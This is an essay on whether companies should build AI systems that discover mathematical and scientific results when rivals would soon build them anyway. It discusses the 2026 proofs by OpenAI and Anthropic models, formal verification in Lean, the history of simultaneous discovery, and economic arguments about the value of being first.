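# Should AI systems that discover theorems and scientific results be built if others would soon build them anyway?

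## What are these systems, and what does a builder have to decide?

A discovery system is an AI system that finds and checks new theorems or scientific results largely by itself. In the autumn of 2026, discovery systems at two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics within weeks of each other. If one company holds back and another has nearly the same system three months later, holding back delays the discoveries by three months and may do little else. On that view, the case for restraint looks weak, and so does the case for hurrying, which gains only the same three months. How far the view holds depends partly on old arguments in moral philosophy and partly on how the systems work and what people do with them.

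### How a discovery system works

The core of the system is a large language model, a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text until it can write text, including mathematics and computer code. When someone gives the model a problem, it lists possible approaches, and many copies of it, called agents, try different ones at once. They run calculations, look up papers, draft partial proofs and check one another's drafts for errors. Most of this work fails, but nobody has to read through the failures, because a checker then accepts or rejects each finished result automatically.

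Anthropic published an unusually detailed description of such a search in August 2026. An employee who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude, to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on the prime numbers. The model generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. On a second request, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 agents, which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of small programs and made thousands of numerical checks. Human input during that time was mostly encouragement to keep going. The search did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the points the hypothesis concerns obey it, and the model raised the proven share to 67.2 per cent. Agents then looked for counterexamples, downloaded 54 papers to check whether the result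 was already known, and proved it again from scratch. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the argument, while the model and another employee translated it into Lean.

Lean is a programming language for proofs that dates to 2013 (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). A mathematician, or now often a model, rewrites an argument in Lean with every step explicit, producing a formal proof. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms, however the proof was produced (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, 2026). The kernel cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the theorem people care about. A person has to check that by reading the statement and the definitions it rests on, which is usually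 much less work than reading the proof.

Developers can also use the checker's verdicts to train the model. When an attempt ends in an accepted proof, the developer adjusts the model to make similar attempts more likely, a procedure called reinforcement learning. No person has to grade the attempts, so the developer can repeat this on a huge scale, and a better model then finds more proofs to learn from. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods behind that proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", a category in which he includes AI research. His claim about AI research is a prediction, but the general point fits the order in which the systems have advanced from field to field.

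### Why mathematics came before the laboratory

A program can check mathematical work quickly and with little computing power, and it is very hard to get a wrong result past it. The research group Epoch AI limited its benchmark of unsolved research problems, described in *FrontierMath*, to those whose solutions a program can verify, so that it could mark answers at scale. Writing formal proofs used to be the slow part. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community effort in 2024 to put the proof of Fermat's last theorem into Lean, and expected it to take years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude did it in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Such work suits a large group of agents because one agent can build on another's result without having to trust that agent. In this project, Anthropic reports, each intermediate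 theorem was a "card" in a shared graph, and a proof was added to its card only after it had been accepted.

No program can check a laboratory result the way a proof assistant's kernel checks a formal proof, and a model can propose hypotheses far faster than any laboratory can test them. Cells take days to grow, reagents cost money, and the same experiment run twice gives slightly different numbers. A negative result may mean that the idea was wrong or that the batch was bad. Experiments also often measure a proxy for the quantity that matters. For example, a compound that kills tumour cells in a dish may not work in a patient, and finding out takes years.

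In laboratory science, the systems have done best where measurement was already automated. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of reaction mixtures, Ginkgo's robotic laboratory mixed them and measured the yield, and the data went back to the model for the next batch. The test protein glows, so a machine can read the yield directly. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the cost of making the protein was 40 per cent below the previous best. That saving is useful but modest, and progress was much slower than in mathematics that autumn.

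### October and November 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. The average result used roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI says almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

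Their analysis, four days after the release, is also the best guide to the quality of the results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. It claimed full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27 per cent, so the model fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it was given. A low success rate hardly matters when a checker can identify the correct proofs, but only 42 per cent of the results came with a complete formal proof, and mathematicians have to read the others. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and fourteen more had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

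Some of the results were major. A 199-page paper from October came closer to the Riemann hypothesis than any earlier work. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The zeros that matter all have real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all have real part 1/2. The paper proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Its formal statement took nine lines, so a specialist could quickly see what the proof established. The result did not come from the standard three-hour procedure and presumably cost much more.

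Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the whole hypothesis, years before forecasters had expected one. He had found it with Claude, in a version that *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) identifies as unreleased. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered the search towards the right analogue of that setting. He credits Claude with the decisive step, a way of imitating over the whole numbers a device that an older proof had used in a more tractable number system. The October papers are clearer examples of a discovery system's work, as defined at the start, because a specialist guided this proof for weeks. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, and Mowshowitz reads its first entry as an argument that OpenAI had announced on the day of its release.

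Alpöge published only Lean code, without a conventional paper. Maier gives its size as 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Nobody could referee this much code in the ordinary way, but that wasn't necessary. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes four checks that volunteers carried out in about a day.

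They began with a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already vetted, in Lean's shared library of mathematics, Mathlib. Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's code on their own machines and got the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was identical to Mathlib's statement, which rules out a proof of some subtly easier claim. Finally, several checkers written in different programming languages checked the proof itself. Two of them have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The checkers ran on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not affect them. On 21 November the communities declared "full confidence" in the result. Maier notes that a few of the slowest runs were still going the next morning, and that no check had rejected the proof. Within about a day, people with no access to the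 model could know that its result was right.

### Four courses, and two separate choices

A company that could soon finish a system like these has four main options. It can build now. It can wait, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met, such as better security against theft. It can build only a restricted system, such as one that works in a few fields or is open only to vetted researchers. Or it can seek an agreement under which all the builders slow down together, with or without governments to enforce it. In practice, companies combine these options. By October, OpenAI had built its model, used it and published the results, but it kept the model in house and said it was working towards a responsible release.

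Building a system is also a separate decision from using it on a particular problem, as the events of September 2026 show. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow can break down under them was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars in 2000. OpenAI already had its new model when people there heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of these problems. It then ran the model on the problems that remained open, with about 10,000 agents and at a cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). After about 88 hours the agents had a proof that the flow can break down, and translating it into Lean took another 17, according to the company's account quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes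 Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Willison also reports that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on that one problem and produced some 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which such models write. OpenAI went from the decision to a verified proof in less than a week, but had taken far longer to make the model.

The second choice can matter morally in its own right. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, lists work in high-dimensional geometry and group theory beside work in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind many newer encryption schemes. The same model found all ten solutions, using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. Unlike an advance in group theory, which threatens nobody, an advance in the mathematics of encryption may be dual-use knowledge, which serves both helpful and destructive ends. A builder could decline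 to look for such an advance and still build the system.

That restraint lasts only as long as the builder controls who uses the system. A company that sells open access at a few hundred dollars a problem has handed the second choice to its customers. A builder who defends the first choice by promising to make the second one well should therefore explain how it will keep control, and the restricted course is the natural place to look for a way to do so.

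### Counting the difference a builder makes

To judge any of these courses, we have to compare it with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if this builder had not built. The delay is the time between the date this builder would finish, not the date it decides to build, and the date someone else would have finished without it. The delay can be different for a system and for a theorem. A rival might be days away from a given proof if it already has a comparable model, or a year away if it still has to train one.

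With those two terms, a rough sum gives the difference that a builder makes:

*difference ≈ (benefit per month − harm per month) × months of delay + gain from shaping + effect on rivals*

The product at the front is the net gain from earlier arrival. It is the benefit to the world of having the results sooner minus the harm from having the dangers sooner, counted only for the length of the delay. If the next system would have found the same cure three months later, the first builder gets credit for only three months of the cure.

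The gain from shaping is the value, good or bad, of having this builder make the system in this way instead of leaving it to the next builder. It includes the effects of decisions about security, who gets access and which problems to work on, and these effects can last long after the delay ends.

The effect on rivals is how one builder's decision changes how fast and how carefully the others work. A triumphant announcement may push them to cut testing short, a published method may save them months of work, and a pause may make it easier for them to pause too.

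Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system brings 10 units of benefit and 4 of harm each month, and the nearest rival is three months behind. Arriving earlier is then worth 18 units. If this builder guards the system less well than the rival would have, and the lasting harm from that is 25 units, building comes out at minus 7 before counting any effect on rivals. If the rival is instead two years behind, arriving earlier is worth 144 units, far more than the 25 lost to weaker security. When the rival is close behind, the gain or loss from arriving earlier is small, so the decision depends mainly on the difference in security and the effect on rivals.

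The four courses affect the sum differently. A builder who waits six months when a rival is three months behind delays the results by only three months and gives up the chance to shape the technology. A restricted system lowers both the benefit and the harm per month, but only until someone else releases an unrestricted one. An agreement changes the length of the delay because it changes when the others would finish.

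Disasters are the hardest effects to classify. If a misuse would happen whoever built the system, building early only makes it happen sooner, so the harm belongs in the first term. A catastrophe that one builder would cause and the next would avoid belongs under shaping and counts in full, however soon the next builder would have followed. Two people who agree on every fact about a system can reach opposite verdicts because they classify the same disaster differently.

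Some moral objections do not fit into such a sum. A person may hold that it is wrong to help make something dangerous even if someone else would make it, or that a company may not expose people to a risk they never accepted. Other objections concern wrongs to particular people. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related fluid problems with Alpöge and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When OpenAI announced its own proof, Buckmaster published a statement, quoted by Willison, saying he had asked whether the company's model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. He said he was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer about training. That exchange does not establish that OpenAI misused the drafts. But if a builder did use a scientist's private work without permission, the scientist would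 have a complaint against it, and releasing the theorem a few weeks earlier would not weaken that complaint.

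## How soon would someone else have built it?

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. They argued that once the necessary knowledge exists, someone will take the next step. A builder who says "someone else would have done it soon" relies on the same idea, but also makes a claim about timing.

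### How far apart discoverers have been

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "multiples" for discoveries that two or more people made independently. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 of them, and his *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) reports that 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. Two years later, he reported that the discoveries were within a year of each other in 20 per cent of cases, some within the same week, and between one and two years apart in another 18 per cent. In 34 per cent, the gap was ten years or more. The median gap was therefore between two and ten years, much longer than the few months that people in AI usually have in mind.

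Gaps that long were possible because the second discoverer had not heard of the first. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and botanists found them again in 1900. Today a published result usually stops everyone else working on it, so a rival who would have finished a month later is never recorded. Merton thought that many discoveries that seem to have had one discoverer would have been made by others too if publication had not stopped them. His list omits these rivals, which makes the gap between discoverers look longer than it was. It also omits discoveries that nobody else was near, which makes the gap look shorter. It is hard to say which omission matters more.

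The historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a simple model in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), in which 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for such cases, gives 368 apples with no hands on them, 368 with one, 184 with two, 61 with three and 15 with four. Merton's counts for two, three and four discoverers are close to this, at 179, 51 and 17. In this model a picker has a 37 per cent chance of being alone, so about 63 discoverers in 100 had a replacement. If the average rises to three hands per apple, the chance of being alone falls to 5 per cent.

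The model doesn't include time, so it can't give the length of a delay, and nobody can count the untouched apples. But it may help explain why famous problems are a special case. AI companies aim at the same short list of well-known conjectures, so the average number of hands on those must be well above one. The essay *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* compares two discoveries that differ in how many people were pursuing them. Carl Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772 and Joseph Priestley did so independently in 1774, so without Scheele the world would have waited about two years. Richard Montague brought tools from logic into the study of meaning in language when hardly anyone else was thinking of using them there, and the essay suggests that without him linguists would probably have waited a long time.

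Later researchers found better ways to date independent discoveries of the same result. In *Scooped!*, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit the structures of proteins. The bank records both when a team deposits a structure and when the structure becomes public. If a second team deposits the same structure before the first team's is public, the second team cannot have copied it from the bank. The difference between the date of a finding and the date of its release is just as important for AI.

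### Which October dates to compare

The best-documented case of two discovery systems reaching the same result at about the same time concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of clauses with three variables each can be made true by some choice of true and false for its variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that every method for solving 3-SAT needs time of at least $2^{cn}$ for some fixed positive number c, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026 models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found a faster method, which refutes the hypothesis. Both methods also count all the solutions, which is a harder problem.

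Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input. OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. People who say the two companies were ten days apart are comparing the date Anthropic's model found the algorithm with the date OpenAI published its result.

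| What is compared | Anthropic | OpenAI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding with release | found 16 October | released 26 October | 10 days |
| Release with release | 26 October, California time | 26 October | hours |
| Finding with finding | 16 October | 25 October at the latest | unknown; Anthropic at most 9 days ahead |

The two companies published within hours of each other. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that both made their announcements on the same Monday, while Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, says Anthropic's came later. Anthropic's paper is time-stamped early on 27 October in universal time, which was still the evening of the 26th in California. Anthropic had held its algorithm for ten days before publishing, so the release dates are a poor guide to how far apart the research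 was.

The dates of the findings would be a better guide, but only one is known. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's manuscript is dated 25 October, so its model had the proof by then. OpenAI says it first asked outside experts how to release the results, so the model probably had the proof earlier, and OpenAI may even have been the first to find it.

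On any of these comparisons, if one company had withheld its result, the delay would have been days or at most a few weeks. Anthropic's model needed only 14 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of what OpenAI's agents produced on the Navier–Stokes problem. Once a company has such a model, finding a theorem like this one takes little compute, but the model itself is hard to replace. The tie is also a single case, and people noticed it because it was a tie. OpenAI announced results in harmonic analysis and quantum field theory on the same day, and we can't tell from the 3-SAT dates how close Anthropic was to those.

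### The distance between laboratories

Estimates of the gap between whole systems usually come from the companies or from benchmark scores. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces a passage from 30 November in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His view deserves some weight because he sees unreleased models and hears about others, but he did not present it as a measurement.

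Epoch AI has tried to measure the gaps by combining scores from many benchmarks into one scale and tracking how long each group's best model took to match the score of the best model overall. In October 2025, it estimated that open models, whose files anyone can download and run, lagged the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of about four to fourteen months. The Chinese figure fits Amodei's. Both of Epoch's figures are averages over earlier years, and the range is too wide for a builder to plan safely around the average.

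A more basic problem is that benchmark lags compare models that outsiders can test, and the discovery systems that produced the results of autumn 2026 were unreleased. If a leader keeps its best model in house for six months, a follower can match the leader's public model and still be six months behind. The follower may also have an unreleased model, in which case the benchmark lag can overstate the gap.

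The number of rivals also matters, because the delay ends when the first of them finishes. Suppose three rivals would each take 12 months on average, their finishing dates are independent, and each has the same chance of finishing in any month, however long it has already been working. The expected wait for the first is then about 12 divided by 3, or four months. In reality the rivals buy the same chips and read the same papers, so whatever delays one will often delay all three, and the wait will be longer than four months.

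### What a six-week pause delays

Amodei made his estimate while announcing that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" for a company in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, replied the next day with a much smaller estimate. In its model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

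Six weeks is 42 days, so on this estimate about 5 to 7 per cent of the pause becomes a delay in the thing people are worried about. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that research and development continue during the pause. Staff keep running experiments on existing models, and the company can use what they learn to improve pretraining when it begins.

The pause also holds up only one training run, and its effect fades as later models arrive. Lifland contrasts it with a rule that would make a company wait before using each new model to research better ones. If the rule applied throughout the period in which AI is taking over AI research, a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three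 and a half to five months. Those last estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model with a later milestone, superintelligence. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They say the effect is modest because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Limiting the research directly has a much larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that an explosion of AI-driven progress would be delayed by about a year if, from January 2027, companies could use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power to make models more capable.

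All these numbers are uncertain. The 2 to 3 days is the middle of a set of simulations, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement that short waits achieve little is not independent confirmation. The project also wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does, and its model predicts the largest effect from the kind of rule it recommends. That is no reason to think the model is wrong, but nobody has yet been able to check its forecasts of pauses against a real one.

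More importantly for a builder, the estimate that six weeks of holding back produces only three days of delay doesn't show that rivals are three days behind. The delay is short in large part because Anthropic itself keeps doing research during the pause. A company that stopped all research for six weeks would lose far more of its own progress, and how much progress the world lost would then depend on its rivals. So the figure is good evidence that this type of pause is weak, but the delay between one builder and the next remains almost as uncertain as before.

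### Why "soon" is hard to estimate

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates how uncertain such dates are. According to Mowshowitz, Metaculus, a site that pools many people's predictions, forecast a date in the 2040s in July 2026 and still forecast 2035 a week before the proof. He adds that this is a little unfair, since many forecasters do not keep their numbers up to date, and that the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035 but nowhere near 2026. Claude did no better when asked about the chance of success within a 40-day window, answering 0.05 per cent and saying that anything above 0.5 per cent would be badly miscalibrated.

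After the proof, a betting market on whether someone would settle, before 2028, P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, rose from 5 per cent to over 50 in about a week. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction because the earlier price should already have been above 5 per cent, but he has no strong opinion on the new price.

These forecasts were about when anyone would succeed, not how far the second team was behind the first. Still, if outsiders could not tell that Anthropic was days away from a proof, they are unlikely to know whether its nearest competitor was a month or years away from one. The only other attempt Mowshowitz mentions is by a human mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, whose 940-page manuscript was, by his own account, far from ready.

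Because the delay before someone else succeeds is uncertain, the expected costs and benefits of going first depend on its average, and a small chance of a very long delay can account for most of that average. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival is two months behind and a 10 per cent chance that the next success is five years away. The most likely delay is two months, but the average is 7.8 months, nearly four times as long. Using two months would therefore underestimate both the good and the harm that come from going first.

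A follower who arrived soon after the leader may have been quick only because the leader showed the way. After hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, OpenAI set its model to work on all the open ones, and within days it had the Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof starts with an OpenAI result. According to Computational Complexity, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs of their own by 28 October, two days after the 3-SAT announcements. By then they knew that the hypothesis was false and had a method to simplify, so the two-day gap doesn't show how soon they would have refuted it on their own.

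The same thing happens with whole systems. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slower American progress would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have worse algorithms and models to steal and less capable models to distil (train their own models on the outputs of). If that is right, Chinese companies stay about seven months behind partly by drawing on American work, and without it they might need much longer to reach the same point. This worry has less force in the 3-SAT case, since Anthropic's model had found its algorithm ten days before OpenAI published anything about the problem, and Anthropic describes the two results as independent.

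Publication dates can also make followers look slower than they would have been if the leader had held back. Some teams drop a problem when they see that it is solved, or publish later than they could have because there is no longer any hurry.

A company that wants to go ahead has an interest in estimating that its rivals are close, because it can then tell itself that stopping would achieve nothing. Its employees may be sincere, but they usually cannot see inside a rival's laboratory, so little will correct them if they are wrong. Companies also have a reason to claim the opposite, since investors like to hear that a company is far ahead. In his post, Amodei used the closeness of the race to show how much Anthropic was giving up by waiting. Evidence such as dated files or tests by outsiders is a better guide to how close the rivals are, because it would have come out the same whatever the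 company wanted to be true.

### The German bomb

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of a misjudged rival. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin in December 1938. Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, and after March 1939 it controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. Physicists who had fled Hitler had good reason to fear that Germany would get a bomb first. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that the country might be in a race, but admitted that he had no indication of the enemy's progress.

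Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, thought of the atomic bomb in 1939 but put the idea aside until Germany invaded Poland. As he recalled in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he reasoned that if Germany could make the weapon, only the threat of retaliation in kind would stop Hitler from using it. Early in 1944 he joined the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory in New Mexico.

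By then Germany was hardly competing to build a bomb. After Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, in June 1942, Germany supported a modest reactor programme rather than an industrial effort to make a bomb. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos seized papers in Strasbourg which showed that German physicists were still trying to get a reactor to work, as Enrico Fermi's team had done in Chicago in December 1942. The Germans still had no working reactor when the war ended, so they were more than two years behind at an early stage of the work and further behind on the later stages.

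Late in 1944, James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told Rotblat that the Germans had given up on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and was gone by Christmas. He had been there because he believed the Germans were competing to build one, and that belief was false. Most of his colleagues stayed. Rotblat remembered some saying that they wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and others saying that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. A few agreed with him but feared for their careers. He was writing forty years later about his own decision, so his account of other people's motives needs some caution.

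The early fear of a German bomb was reasonable. In 1939 nobody could have known what Speer would decide in 1942, and the consequences of being wrong about Hitler would have been enormous. The mistake came later, when the Americans raced for years before making a serious effort to find out how far the Germans had got. When they found out, one physicist changed his plans, but the project continued as before.

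Five years later the Americans made the opposite mistake. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. A CIA memorandum of 20 September, written before the agency knew of the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet device was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos alongside Rotblat, had passed much of the design to Moscow. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

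## What is a discovery worth if it comes only a little earlier?

Soviet physicists would have built the bomb without Fuchs, so if spying brought the first one forward by a year or two, he gave Moscow only that extra time with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom values every discovery this way. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that could outthink people, he describes a discovery as making information arrive earlier than it otherwise would. The information may be worth a great deal, but the discoverer adds only the benefit of having it during the time the world would otherwise have lacked it.

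### The Fields Medal remark

Bostrom introduces the idea with a colleague's joke that the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that its winner was "capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't". In Bostrom's view, a medallist may show great skill by solving a problem that has defeated everyone else, yet do the world little good if somebody would soon have solved it anyway. Bostrom also asks what the same person could have achieved by working on something else.

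Bostrom accepts that having a solution slightly sooner is sometimes immensely valuable. This is most plausible when people put the solution to practical use at once or build further theory on it, provided that theory is itself important and urgent. For other problems, he suggests that if machines or enhanced humans will soon be far better at mathematics and philosophy, people can leave some of the eternal questions to them and work on making sure they arrive. He softens this in a footnote, saying that it is good that some people follow their curiosity and that he wants only some of the best minds to move to problems where an earlier solution matters.

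The advice to wait also applies to discovery systems. A company that expects its next model to find proofs more cheaply loses little by waiting for that model to prove a theorem that has no urgent use.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström expected the joke to anger many of his colleagues, but in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014) he called Bostrom's view wise and balanced. The best objection he could think of was that the value of mathematics lies in the process of discovery, and that ordinary humans have to carry it out. He found this arbitrary and doubted that taxpayers would accept it, since hardly anyone except professional mathematicians can enjoy the proof of Fermat's last theorem.

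One reader replied that mathematicians are trying to understand structures, and that proved theorems are a by-product. Häggström agreed that progress is more than a list of theorems, but asked why the understanding had to belong to unenhanced humans. If understanding is what counts, the discovery was also not complete on 20 November, when Alpöge released 17 million lines of code proving the Riemann hypothesis, because no one had read them.

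### Two proofs on the same day

Häggström also noticed a puzzle in Bostrom's account. Two of his friends, Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund, proved Parisi's conjecture, a formula for the average minimum cost of pairing up two sets when the costs are random. On the day they announced their proof, Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma announced a different one. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that the teams worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing, and that without either team the world would have waited ten more years. On Bostrom's account, each paper is then worthless because the other delivered the same result on the same day. Yet together they brought the proof forward by ten years. A sausage and a bun can also be worth more together than apart, but each of these papers contained a complete proof on its own.

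The economist Robin Hanson accepts that each simultaneous discoverer adds almost nothing. He wrote *The Function of Prizes* after the death of his uncle by marriage, the Fields medallist Atle Selberg, who had fallen out with Paul Erdős in 1949 over credit for a proof about the prime numbers. Hanson argues that if prizes exist to encourage discovery, neither of two simultaneous discoverers should get one. Rewarding only substantial contributions, he says, would encourage researchers to coordinate and spread out over more topics. He grants that independent repetition helps in experimental work, but thinks it helps much less in mathematics.

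A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that nobody can arrange for exactly one team to succeed. Luck affects who succeeds and when, so cutting the reward until nobody duplicates anyone else's work also raises the risk that nobody succeeds. A second team is therefore partly insurance. Suppose the first team has an 80 per cent chance of success, the second is certain to succeed, and the world would wait ten years longer if neither did. The second team then brings the discovery forward by two years on average, although it will usually make no difference.

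That explains much of what is puzzling in Häggström's example. A team deciding whether to carry on should expect to add very little if it is almost sure that the other team will finish. A funder deciding whether to support both teams, or a government making rules for all builders at once, should count the full ten years.

A reply to *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* argues that the second group's duplicated work is never wasted, because that group understands the discovery as soon as it appears and can use it straight away. This head start is worth less the faster everyone else catches up. After the 3-SAT announcements in October, outsiders had simpler proofs within two days, so a second discoverer had little head start over them.

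### Why being first pays more than it is worth

People may spend far more to get information early than having it early is worth to society as a whole. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, shows why with an imaginary community that grows only corn. Each person holds claims to 200 units in a good season and 80 in a bad one, and can trade these claims in advance. Someone who secretly learns that the season will be good can sell his bad-season claims, which he alone knows to be worthless, and buy more good-season claims. He ends up with 333 units instead of 200, and the extra corn comes from his neighbours' harvest. If everybody had learned the news, prices would have adjusted and everyone would have had 200. The community should therefore pay nothing for the forecast, unless people can still act on it, for example by planting something different.

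Hirshleifer calls advance information about the season foreknowledge, because everyone will learn it in due course. He distinguishes it from discovery, where the facts stay hidden until someone finds them. But when a rival is only a month behind, a discovery is much like foreknowledge, because the world will have it in a month whatever the first builder does. The first builder can still receive all the credit for publishing first.

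Several competitors can waste even more than one. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure of his horse expects to make $90 by betting on it, so he would not run the race alone. But several owners, each equally sure, will share the cost. Companies chasing the same theorem are in a similar position if each expects to be first.

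Hirshleifer is agnostic about whether the private gains from discovery are too large or too small overall. The standard view in economics is that there is too little research, because inventors capture only part of the benefit they create. Eli Whitney, for example, patented his cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, mostly without success, to stop people copying it. He could also have bet on how the machine would change the price of cotton and land, but apparently didn't. In a close race, private gains are more likely to be too large, because the benefit to society shrinks as the rival gets nearer, while the prize for coming first may not.

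Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the reward for publishing first, using the deposit and release dates that the Protein Data Bank records for each structure. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams had deposited the same structure before any of them had released it. The losing team had already finished, so it would have published first if the winner had not existed. Its paper was only 2.6 per cent less likely to be published, but received 21 per cent fewer citations. The losing paper got 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations.

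Losing therefore hurts a team much less than it would in a race where the winner takes everything. By Hanson's standard, though, both teams get too much credit. The winner gets more than half the citations for making the structure known perhaps only weeks sooner, and the loser gets nearly half even though its work didn't make the structure known any sooner.

Scientists expect being scooped to be much more common and damaging than it appears to be. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists about a hypothetical project that was ready to submit. On average, the biologists put the chance of being scooped before publication at 27 per cent, when the actual chance appears to be about 3 per cent. They also expected a scooped paper to get 59 per cent fewer citations than its rival. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists think the consequences are catastrophic when they probably aren't.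 These fears may lead scientists to race harder than the actual rewards justify.

### What hurry does to the result

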